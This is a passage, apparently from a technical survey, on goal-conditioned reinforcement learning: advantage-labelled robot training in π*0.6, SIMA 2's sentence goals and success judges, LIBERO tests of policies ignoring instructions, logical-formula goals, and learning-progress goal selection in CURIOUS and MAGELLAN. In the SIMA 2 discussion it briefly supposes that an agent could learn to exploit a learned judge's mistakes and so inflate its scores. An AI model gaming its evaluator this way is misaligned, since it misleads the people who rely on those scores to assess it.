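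In the gambling game, ESPER earned the full 1.0 and the ordinary Decision Transformer earned −0.02. In a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games, CQL 70% and the Decision Transformer 57%. Giving the Decision Transformer twenty times as much data made no difference. Changing ESPER's target varied its win rate from 30% to 80%. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. Paster and colleagues did not test it with other goals, such as images.

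### π\*0.6: better or worse than expected

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a related idea to make its robots faster and more reliable. The company says that human demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from its own practice as well as from demonstrations. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot's joints. Its training method, RECAP, adds an input that marks whether an action turned out better than expected.

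"Better than expected" has an exact meaning, the advantage. A separate network learns to predict from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task is done. People label each episode as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1 and a failed episode ends with a large penalty, so the value V is minus the expected number of remaining steps, and it is very low when failure is likely. The advantage of the action taken at step t is

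A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), where n = N.

Suppose the network predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20. If the robot instead dropped a cup and the prediction rose to 400, the advantage would be −150.

RECAP compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, after the instruction and before the actions. It always labels corrections from a human operator as positive. The model then learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with these labels. When the robot is at work, the label is always positive.

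Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. For each new task, the model learns from demonstrations, then practises. After each round of practice, the researchers retrain the value network on all the data for that task, compute new labels and retrain the policy.

They tested the method with a two-armed robot. The table compares the final models with the same model before it practised on the robot.

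| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | more than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failure rate |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | more than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failure rate |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | about twice as many successes per hour |

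Success rates reached 90% or more on all tasks except the button-up shirt. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Human corrections contributed to some of these gains, but the T-shirt result came from two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts each.

Amin and colleagues also trained on the same T-shirt data with two other methods, PPO and a form of imitation that gives more weight to actions with a high advantage. Both did far worse, barely improving on the model from before practice. The weighted imitation, however, started from a model trained without advantage labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using labels during practice.

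### How much luck the advantage removes

In the gamble example, the recorded behaviour earns 3 on average, which is the value of the starting state. An exact advantage averages over luck. It is 5 − 3 = 2 for the safe action and 1 − 3 = −2 for the gamble, so a policy conditioned on the label "positive" always takes the safe action. But RECAP estimates the advantage from what happened in one recorded episode. A gamble that wins within the next N steps gets 10 − 3 = 7 and a positive label. With a threshold of zero, one positive example in 11 is a lucky gamble, and the policy averages 4.6. That is less than the 5 it would earn by always taking the safe action, but much more than the 1 it would earn with a target return of 10. Luck after those N steps distorts the label less, because the value network predicts an average outcome from that point on.

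The advantage can also help with stitching. Room B has a positive value because some episodes that passed through it earned 1. With a one-step advantage, moving from A to B gets a positive label, even though every episode that made this move failed. With an advantage computed over the rest of the episode, the move doesn't get a positive label. The number of steps, N, therefore determines how much the policy can learn from other episodes and how much luck remains in its labels.

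### Tests and successors in 2026

Other groups soon adopted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to humanoid robots for shops, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses it as a baseline for learning across 96 robots. But exact comparisons are difficult. *RePO-VLA* (2026) had to use an open-source reproduction because the original code and trained models were unavailable, and it does not conclude which method is better.

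Two papers from October 2026 found weaknesses in this approach. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* examined whether policies use the advantage they receive. In a simple version of the method, replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction in which training adjusted the policy. Such a policy may largely ignore its goal, a problem Srivastava and colleagues had also found with their commands. *SimPT* examined the advantage labels. RECAP trains its value network on the same episodes that the network then labels, and a network that had memorised how each episode ended would never rate an action as better than expected. With labels designed to reduce this overfitting, a robot plugged in a network cable in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 18 of 25 for standard RECAP.

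*ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict the label directly, without estimating a continuous score and applying a threshold. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) gives the policy both a predicted value and predicted future states, combining a number with the kind of goal discussed in earlier sections. Physical Intelligence followed π*0.6 with *π0.7* (2026), a single general model that performs as well as models fine-tuned for particular tasks.

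### What a number leaves out

A target return specifies how much reward the agent should collect, while the reward function determines what earns it. Suppose one grid agent earns 1 for picking up the key and another earns 1 for reaching the last column. A target return of 1 is encoded the same way for both but requires different behaviour. Even under a single reward function, the same target return can describe different outcomes. If apples are worth 1 and melons 5, an agent can meet a target of 5 by bringing either five apples or one melon.

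The advantage label is narrower still. It has only two values and describes a short stretch of behaviour more than an outcome, so it is a goal only in a loose sense. In π\*0.6, an instruction such as "make me an espresso" specifies the task, and people judge whether the robot has done it. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues made the test for folding a T-shirt stricter by requiring the collar to face up, and they used a starting position from which the robot often got this wrong. The label was still "Advantage: positive", but after two rounds of 600 attempts judged by the stricter test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

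## Sentences as goals: SIMA 2

Sentences can express goals that coordinates, photographs and target returns cannot. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that carries out written instructions, such as "Gather the berries", in any of several video games. SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as DeepMind's general game-playing agent.

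### From a sentence to keystrokes

SIMA 2 plays from video frames of the screen, using the same controls as a person, and has no access to the game's internal state. It also receives the instruction and a short history of earlier frames, messages and its own output. It produces structured text, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The text can also contain remarks to the user and private reasoning. When a user asked for "the house colored like a ripe tomato", the agent reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and walked there. SIMA 2 is therefore a policy π(a|o,g) where g is the instruction, but it can restate g in plainer words before acting.

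SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, which is less capable than the larger Gemini Pro but fast enough to play in real time. Training begins with imitation, mostly of recordings of people playing in three research environments and seven commercial games, cut into short segments with one instruction each. The researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would keep its general abilities. They also used Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings.

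The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each task has a saved game state, an instruction and a test of success. Contractors explored random game states and suggested several tasks for each, and the researchers removed those that people could not finish within the time limit.

Training on games is essential. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. But it also weakens other abilities. SIMA 2 scores 8% lower than the original model on a programming benchmark, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. Models that write programs instead of pressing keys have since got much further in Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

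### Familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in its training environments, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The test tasks started from saved states that were not in the training data. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), notes that SIMA 1's figure comes from a new and much harder set of tests than its original report used. SIMA 2 came close to people at handling objects but was still weak at combat, which can require a fast chase when a deer escapes.

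The comparison with people needs care. The people tested had already played the games, but some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often failed because they ran out of time. SIMA 2 more often failed because it explored badly.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had never played. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, and in a set of Minecraft tasks called MineDojo, it beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points. It had some success on 26 of the 50 types of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People new to these games succeeded in about 32% of first attempts at selected ASKA tasks and 19% at selected Minecraft tasks. Although SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft, Gemini's training data contained a lot of text and pictures about it. ASKA came out in 2024, so it is the better test of an unfamiliar game.

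Other game-playing agents have appeared since, but their scores come from different tests. *Script2Play*, the system in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), learned from 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations and succeeded in 69.6% of tasks on the OpenHA benchmark, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier trained policy.

### What a sentence can express

In the 50-state grid, no combination of row, column and key could represent "in one of the four corners", and no photograph can express "hold any red object". A short phrase is enough for either goal. A sentence can also specify a relation without fixing a position, as in "Go closer to the rain collector", or give an order of events. For example, SIMA 2 followed an instruction to climb to the second floor, enter a particular room and fetch a headset from the end of the hall.

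Known words can also form new goals, and some agents, such as IMAGINE, compose new sentences as goals for themselves. Eight objects and five places give 40 instructions of the form "put the bowl on the stove", using only 13 names. An agent that has learned what each name contributes could follow all 40 after practising a fraction of them. But an agent might instead learn each sentence as an arbitrary label, like the random numbers that worked well in the ant maze, and then it would not know how to follow a new combination.

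SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so it knew only the words that people had used to annotate its game recordings. SIMA 2 starts with Gemini's vocabulary. It can follow instructions in French, German and Chinese even though its gameplay data was all in English, and it responded to an axe emoji and a tree emoji by chopping down a tree. The team shows these abilities in individual demonstrations and gives no success rates for them.

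### Who decides whether the goal has been met

The instruction "Go closer to the rain collector" doesn't specify how close the agent must get. A coordinate goal comes with a tolerance, but with a sentence, a judge has to decide whether the agent got close enough. The SIMA team used programs, people and another language model as judges.

In research environments, a program can check the true positions of objects. Programs can rarely get this information from commercial games, so the team wrote programs that read text on the screen, look for certain colours or examine the agent's key presses. These programs need little compute, but they can only detect outcomes that leave a visible trace. They can also count accidents as successes, for example when an agent opens every menu in turn and briefly passes through the right one. The current tests therefore often require the text to stay on the screen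 for several seconds, and some limit how many actions the agent may take after it succeeds. *GTAGym* (2026) avoids reading the screen by adapting the missions of a commercial game and checking success in the game engine.

When no simple program could judge a task, five people rated each video, because raters don't always agree. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. Extra raters help less when the instruction is unclear, since all five may misread it the same way. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in both human and automatic evaluations, so the improvement does not depend on one kind of evaluation.

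The learned judge is a Gemini model that scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Its scoring guide covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted this guide until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of paired attempts, but *SIMA 2* gives no error rate for the judge.

Even a low error rate in the judge matters when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and the judge recognises every success but also passes 5% of the failures. The judge then passes 50 successes and about 48 failures, so nearly half of the attempts it marks as successful are failures.

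### Tasks that Gemini sets

With a learned judge, the agent can practise without people. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed a task based on the current situation, SIMA 2 attempted it, and a second Gemini model scored the attempt. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. The task-setting model also received the scores, so it could target SIMA 2's weak skills, such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu.

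The team first tested the judge alone, with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them and eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. However, the same judge provided both the training signal and the final scores, so an agent that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would show the same improvement. The scoring guide also rewards avoiding unnecessary movements, so an agent could outscore people just by making fewer of them.

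In a further test that provides better evidence, people instructed SIMA 2 step by step through the early stages of ASKA after it had practised tasks set by Gemini. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before the practice. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive 3D worlds. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, although the learned judge again produced these scores.

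The system is autotelic by Colas and colleagues' standard if the task-setting model counts as part of the agent. People still wrote the prompt that directed that model towards skills such as gathering resources and building.

### Describing an attempt afterwards

Hindsight relabelling is harder with sentences than with positions because many sentences can describe the same attempt. A recording of someone cutting down a tree could be labelled "chop down the tree", "gather wood" or "walk into the forest". The choice of label determines which instruction the agent learns to associate with those actions.

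Some of SIMA 2's training data uses this kind of label. A person plays freely, then watches the recording and describes what they did. The SIMA team acknowledges that these descriptions don't necessarily match what the player intended at the time. If a player runs from a monster, stumbles on a cave and later writes "find the cave", the agent learns to run from monsters in order to find caves. Relabelled states have the same bias towards lucky outcomes. To reduce this bias, the team also recorded pairs of people, one giving live instructions and the other playing, so that each instruction came before the actions.

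The team also used programs to relabel recordings. It ran its tests of success on all the human recordings to find moments when a goal happened to be met, then paired each moment with a nearby earlier or later game state to create new tasks for reinforcement learning. This method needs no description, but it covers only goals that already have a program. Xu and colleagues' method, in which a second model infers the sentence from a video, is more flexible, but an error in the description becomes an error in the goal. If the model mislabels a video of a robot touching a cup as one of it picking the cup up, the robot learns that touching is enough.

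### Policies that ignore the sentence

A policy may not use the sentence it is given. Several groups have tested this with vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the tests in seven ways and measured the effect on ten models' success rates. Rewriting the instructions in richer, more complex language lowered success by 25 percentage points on average. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% to 82%, and π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, fell from 94% to 61%. Moving the camera instead lowered π0's success to 16%.

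A model may cope with new wording because it understands the instruction or because it ignores it. To distinguish the two, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the suite of tasks with different objects, but fell substantially on the suite of long tasks. They then changed which object the robot should take, for instance asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robot usually still reached for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly concluded that scores above 90% on this benchmark largely reflect memorised behaviour.

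The benchmark's design explains much of this. In an experiment of 21,350 episodes, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT with instructions that conflicted with what the scene suggested. The model ignored the instruction wherever the layout of the objects already predicted the task. Imitation gives it no reason to use the instruction in those cases, because if the picture alone identifies the task in every recording, the goal adds no information about the right action. Hyeon and colleagues write this as I(A; G | O) = 0. If one scene allows ten equally likely goals, identifying the right one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which only the instruction can supply.

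*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a general command such as "do something". The table gives π0's success rates with and without one of the paper's methods for making the model less sensitive to wording.

| LIBERO suite | How its tasks differ | π0 told to "do something" | With the added method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | same goal, different starting arrangements | 29% | 79% |
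| Object | each target has its own set of other objects | 43% | 96% |
| Goal | ten goals in one scene | 2% | 5% |
| Long | each task takes many steps | 30% | 69% |

A policy with no information about which of ten goals it has been given should average no more than about 10%, and both results for the Goal suite are below that. In the other suites, the picture is usually enough to identify the task. Low scores in those suites for π0 without the added method do not show that it was using the meaning of the instructions, since an unfamiliar sentence can disrupt a model's actions even when the picture contains all the information needed. The added method removes most of this disruption, but it can't recover an unstated goal.

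Swapping the target is a more direct test, but a robot may match the words "tomato sauce" to the right bottle and still fail because it has never practised grasping that bottle from that position. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) therefore measures whether the gripper touches the named object, even if the robot doesn't finish the task. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that are possible in familiar scenes but rare or absent in the training data.

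A policy that ignores language is unaffected by any change of wording, so passing a test with paraphrases doesn't show that a policy uses language. These tests also rank models differently. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para, which consists entirely of paraphrases.

The proposed remedies address different causes. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training datasets were unique, which suggests collecting more varied instructions. More varied wording won't be enough, though, if each scene still has only one task. *LangForce* (2026) changes the training method instead. The ordinary model's predictions about which object to move were too confident before it received the instruction, so *LangForce* trains the model to keep those predictions uncertain when it has only the picture.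 This improved results on the Goal suite, where the instruction matters most, and made little difference on the other suites, where ordinary models already score above 95%.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts a separate planner between the user and the controller, the part of the model that moves the robot arm. The planner turns different wordings of a request into the same simple commands, so the controller never receives the original sentence. If the planner misinterprets the request, the controller gets the wrong goal.

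SIMA 2's training avoids the main flaw in LIBERO because contractors suggested several tasks for the same game state, and a policy that ignored the instruction could not do well on all of them. This is a reason to expect SIMA 2 to use its instructions, although success rates alone do not measure how much each word affects its behaviour.

### Goals as logical formulas

A goal written as a logical formula can have some of the flexibility of a sentence without its vagueness. XLand, a family of simulated 3D games that DeepMind introduced in 2021, built goals from predicates, statements that are either true or false in a given state. An agent might have to hold a yellow sphere, or be near a purple cube while another player could not see it. Designers combined such predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and the simulator checked exactly whether the combined goal was met.

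XLand's formulas describe single states. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time, so a formula can describe a whole sequence of events. *DeepLTL* (2024) trains policies to follow such formulas, including ones that they did not meet in training. One of its test environments, LetterWorld, is a grid with letters on some of its squares. Part of one goal there is

F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g)).

F means "at some point from now on" and ∧ means "and", so the formula means "at some point the agent is on e, and at some point from then on it is on f, and at some point from then on it is on g." This is more precise than the instruction "visit e, f and g in order". Under the formula, the agent may visit g early as long as it returns to it after f, so a route through g, e, f and g succeeds, while a route through only g, e and f fails.

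A program can track this goal with four memory states: nothing reached yet, e reached, f reached after e, and g reached after both. Combined with the 50-state grid, that gives at most 200 states, far fewer than if the agent had to remember every cell it had visited. Temporal logic can also express goals such as avoiding a square forever or returning to one repeatedly, which have no final state that a photograph could show.

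When a goal is a formula, the policy's instructions and the test of success have the same meaning, so no judge has to interpret them. But someone has to write a test for each predicate, and the formula is only as exact as those tests. A test for "near", for example, depends on an arbitrary distance. The program records which square the agent is on in LetterWorld, but checking that "the plate is clean" in a kitchen requires a detector, which brings back the errors of a learned judge. The vocabulary is also fixed, so a user can't ask for a red house by describing it as the color of a ripe tomato. Translating ordinary requests into formulas would make goals easier to state, but the translator would have to decide what the user meant.

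In SIMA 2's reinforcement learning, the policy receives its goal as a sentence, and a program checks the result. This keeps the goal encoding flexible and the rewards consistent, but the program's test for success can differ from what the sentence means.

### When the goal is a prompt

Language-model agents that use computers also receive their tasks as text. The agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) used Gemini models to take part in four computer-vision competitions. At each step, it chose an action based on the task inputs q and the history h of its observations and actions, so its policy can be written π(a|h,q), with q in place of g. Changing q from one competition's task to another's changed the agent's behaviour, while the system prompt and the available mouse and keyboard actions stayed the same.

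But q contains more than a goal. Here it included instructions for the software and any reference images or videos, which explain how to do the task as well as what to achieve. Other prompts contain facts about the user or limits on what the agent may do. In the grid, such information would be part of the observation or the rules of the environment.

A prompt also doesn't have to come with a goal-achievement function. The competition agent decided when to press "submit", and the organisers' tests then scored its answer. In everyday use there may be no test, only a user who is satisfied or not. Language models may have trained on many tasks with tests, but a user can write a prompt for which nobody has defined success.

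Finally, g usually stays constant during an episode, but a conversation can change the agent's goal at any time. In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2, working with Gemini Pro, to do the opposite of every later instruction. When the user then said "Go right", the agent went left, so its goal depended on both sentences. A language-model agent will also still produce actions when its prompt contains no task.

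## Goals selected by learning progress: CURIOUS and MAGELLAN

People chose the goals, or the distribution of goals, for most of the agents described so far. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues at Inria, the French computer-science institute, argue that an agent in an open-ended world should choose its own goals. Two of their systems, a simulated robot arm from 2018 and a language-model agent from 2025, practise the goals on which their success rate is changing fastest.

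### The case for letting an agent choose

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) starts from how children learn. Children choose their own goals, without an engineer to supply targets, a curriculum or training examples, and what they learn from one goal helps them with others. A child who aimed only at walking or using a tool from the start would find it extremely hard to learn, because early attempts rarely bring any reward and the rewards that do come can mislead.

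There is also a practical argument, which *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2022) illustrates with a company that has a team of robots to clean its offices. The company could list every task in advance, but the list would be long and would change unexpectedly. Instead, it could leave the robots in the offices for a while to find out what they can do there.

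Experiments by Forestier and colleagues in a 2D simulation, in Minecraft and on a humanoid robot give more direct evidence that the approach works for machines than the comparison with children does. Agents that explored many objects learned to control a particular target object far more efficiently than agents that explored only that object. However, the next section describes agents that explored well with a single fixed goal.

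### Degrees of autotelic agent

The word "autotelic" combines the Greek for "self" and "end". In their survey, Colas and colleagues use it for agents that are both goal-conditioned and intrinsically motivated, meaning that their rewards come from their own learning rather than from a task someone has set. A bonus for visiting rare states is an intrinsic reward, but an agent can collect it without having a goal.

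Besides learning how to act, an autotelic agent may have to learn four things:

| What the agent may learn | Example supplied by people | Example learned by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| goal encoding | coordinates of a block | a vector from an autoencoder |
| range of possible goals | a square on the table | outcomes it has already produced |
| which goal to choose | a uniform random draw | goals on which it is improving |
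| how to judge success | distance within a tolerance | an estimate of the steps remaining |

An agent counts as autotelic if it chooses its own goals, even at random, so systems can be autotelic to different degrees. The survey classifies 27 autotelic systems. In 12 of them, people supply both the goal encodings and the test of success. Another 9 learn the encodings but not the test, including Nair and colleagues' agent, which generated its own goal images. The remaining 6 learn both.

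### The goal exploration loop

Forestier and colleagues call their general method an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. It repeats these steps:

1. Observe the starting state and choose a goal from the goal space.
2. Run the policy for one episode with that goal as its input, with some random variation in the actions.
3. Score the episode using the goal-achievement function.
4. Use the score to update an estimate of how useful it is to practise that goal.
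5. Train the policy on stored episodes, including those collected for other goals.
6. If the agent also learns its goals, update the encodings, the range of goals and the test of success.

Hindsight experience replay already includes steps 2, 3 and 5. The main addition is using the estimate from step 4 to make the next choice in step 1. That choice matters because the agent doesn't know at the start which goals are easy, which are impossible and which it must learn before it can achieve others.

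### Measuring learning progress

Learning progress is the change in an agent's success rate on a goal. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, estimate it from test episodes in which the agent acts without random variation. If Cᵢ(n) is the success rate over the last l tests of goal i, after n tests in all, then

LPᵢ = Cᵢ(n) − Cᵢ(n − l).

The agent chooses goal i out of N goals with probability

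P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|,

where ε is the share of choices made at random.

Suppose an arm's success rate stays at 0.95 for touching a cube, rises from 0.30 to 0.50 for pushing it, and stays at 0 for stacking it. With ε = 0.2, the agent chooses pushing with probability 0.2/3 + 0.8, or about 87%, and touching and stacking with probability about 7% each. The agent needs the random choices because stacking may become learnable once the arm can push, and it can only discover this by trying to stack again.

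The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. If its success rate for touching fell from 0.95 to 0.75, it would choose touching and pushing each about 47% of the time.

These estimates need many tests. If an agent's true success rate on a goal stays at 50%, the measured rate still differs by about 0.18 on average between one set of ten tests and the next, which is nearly as large as the real progress on pushing. With a hundred tests in each set, the average difference falls to about 0.06, but testing takes ten times as long.

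The quantity the agent uses to measure progress also matters. Colas and colleagues mention an earlier system that used errors in the agent's value estimates and did no better than choosing goals at random. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring success after the agent has had a chance to adapt to each task, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Choosing by rarity or by difficulty

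Other selection rules favour rare outcomes. Olivier Sigaud, who co-wrote the survey, explains in lecture slides on goal selection that the goals imagined by Nair and colleagues' agent resembled outcomes it had already achieved, so nothing pushed it towards new ones. A successor called Skew-Fit makes rare states more likely to be chosen as goals. The survey also classes Go-Explore, another exploration method, as selecting for novelty.

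A preference for rare outcomes helps only if the agent can learn to bring them about. If a cube out of the arm's reach moves at random, it keeps appearing in new positions, but the agent can't learn to control it. An agent that always moves on to new goals may also forget old ones. Sigaud gives the example of MEGA, which takes its goals from rarely reached regions and reaches many goals without mastering them.

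Another approach is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty. GoalGAN trains a neural network to generate goals that the agent reaches neither almost always nor almost never. Colas and colleagues object in their survey that a goal can be of intermediate difficulty because of chance. If success depends on a coin toss, the success rate stays at 50% however long the agent practises, and this approach keeps selecting that goal. The agent's true learning progress on it is zero, although an estimate from a few tests may not be.

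*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a more recent survey, describes other rules for selecting tasks. One favours tasks on which the agent does worse than a stronger reference agent. This rule also avoids the coin toss, since the reference agent can't do better than 50% either. Another rule, for language-model agents, selects tasks that match the agent's past failures.

### CURIOUS: a robot arm with impossible goals

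*CURIOUS* uses a version of the simulated arm from hindsight experience replay, with two cubes on the table. The agent has four types of goal: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a point on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. It estimates its progress on each type, using a tenth of its episodes as tests. It chooses a type with the formula above and then draws the exact target at random. The same probabilities determine what it learns from stored episodes, so if it chooses pushing 60% of the time, about 60% of its training samples are for pushing.

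The policy receives a list of numbers with a separate place for the target of each goal type. All the places are zero except the active type's, and a marker shows which type that is. A simpler encoding that required all the targets at once never succeeded, because the arm can't hold its gripper at one point while placing a cube at another. A single policy for all types learned the achievable goals in about 250,000 episodes, compared with about 450,000 when each type had its own policy.

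In one run, the agent learned to reach, then to push, and then to lift and stack, although nobody had specified this order. When its success at lifting fell after about 80,000 episodes, it practised lifting more often.

Colas and colleagues then added up to seven types of impossible goal, in which the arm had to push randomly moving cubes that it couldn't reach. With all seven, an agent that chooses types at random pursues achievable goals in only 4/11 of its episodes, so it should learn at about 36% of its normal speed. The advantage of choosing by learning progress grew with the number of impossible types.

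In another test, a simulated sensor fault made the agent perceive one of the cubes at a shifted position. Agents that chose by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000.

These are clear gains over random choice, but *CURIOUS* does not compare learning progress with rarity or intermediate difficulty. People had sorted the goals into a few types, which makes progress much easier to estimate. However, an average over a type would hide any large differences in difficulty between its targets.

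### MAGELLAN: predicting progress on sentences

Goals written as sentences are harder to sort by hand, because there can be millions of them and it may not be clear which ones require similar skills. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict its own success on any goal, so it can estimate its progress even on goals it has rarely or never tried.

MAGELLAN was tested in Little-Zoo, a text game with 25 objects: water and six each of furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. A goal combines an instruction to grasp or grow one of these objects with a list of four objects in the scene. This gives 2 × 25⁵ goals, or about 19.5 million. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a baby cow and feed the grown cow to the baby lion. This takes at least 10 actions, and the limit is 15.

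About 92% of the goals are impossible, and some are hard to recognise as impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a coyote in a scene with only water, a baby elephant, a baby coyote and a baby cow. The coyote has to be fed a grown herbivore, but there is no seed, so the agent can't feed the elephant or the cow to make them grow.

The main experiment used a sample of 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes. An agent that chose goals evenly would try each one only 20 times, which is too few to measure a change in success rate. Regularly testing every goal is also impractical, because a single round at the paper's setting of 2,048 tests per goal would take 51 million episodes.

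MAGELLAN replaces these tests with predictions:

1. The language model reads the goal and the scene, and a small added network turns its internal representation into a predicted chance of success.
2. Training adjusts the predictions to fit the results of the last 5,000 episodes.
3. The agent stores the last 100 versions of the predictor. Its learning progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the oldest version's prediction and the newest one's.
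4. The agent chooses goals in proportion to this difference. The share of random choices starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

If the agent starts to succeed at growing carrots, its predicted success with tomatoes can rise too, so it may begin to practise growing tomatoes without having tried it. The agent is built on Flan-T5, a 248-million-parameter model that is small by current standards. It uses one small set of added weights for acting and another for predicting.

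### Results in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals. The first chose at random. The second estimated learning progress for each goal separately, from a record of that goal's results. The third estimated progress for groups of goals that people had defined, including a group of all the impossible goals. Each method had eight training runs.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four types of achievable goal. The agent with expert groups learned faster. When it explored at random, it picked a group first, so it could easily avoid the impossible goals. MAGELLAN picked individual goals when it explored. Because 20% of its choices were random and 80% of the goals were impossible, it spent about 16% of its episodes on impossible goals through random choice alone.

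The researchers also tested the predictions on goals that the agents had never practised. The last three columns of this table give the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower numbers are better:

| Type of goal | Share of training goals | Fewest actions | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
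| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The perfect score on carnivores for the method that keeps separate records is misleading, because that method predicts a success rate of zero for every new goal and the agents trained with it never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated how well the agent's skill with carnivores would carry over to new scenes.

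In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the training goals with new ones at various points in training. If the swap came while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN continued with the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the method that used expert groups. If it came when the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but was making no progress on other goals, MAGELLAN's estimates gave no guidance, and the method with expert groups found learnable goals sooner.

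The language model's existing knowledge was not enough to organise the goals. Before training, its representations of the goals had no visible structure. When the researchers kept the model fixed and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. With the full method, the model learned to place similar goals close together and grouped many impossible goals by the missing object, such as water.

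The experiments compared MAGELLAN with random goal selection and other ways of estimating learning progress. They show that better estimates help, but they don't compare learning progress with rarity or intermediate difficulty as a way to choose goals. The researchers also reduced the share of impossible goals from 92% to 80%, partly because random exploration otherwise took too long to find anything learnable. A larger space of sentences could make this problem worse, since most combinations of words don't describe anything an agent can do. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

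### CARL: random goals in an artificial world

An agent may not need a sophisticated rule for choosing goals if people design its goal space well. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called CARL that draws its goals uniformly at random. CARL acts on Lenia, a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell's value rises if a weighted sum of the values around it is close to a set level, and otherwise falls. Some patterns, called solitons, sustain themselves and often move across the grid.

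CARL can add to the values in a small area, reduce them or do nothing. Its goal has three parts: a target for the total of all cell values (the mass), a cost c for each intervention, and the update rule that the grid will follow. The reward at each step is

r = −√(|M − τ|/N) − c · [1 if the agent intervenes, otherwise 0],

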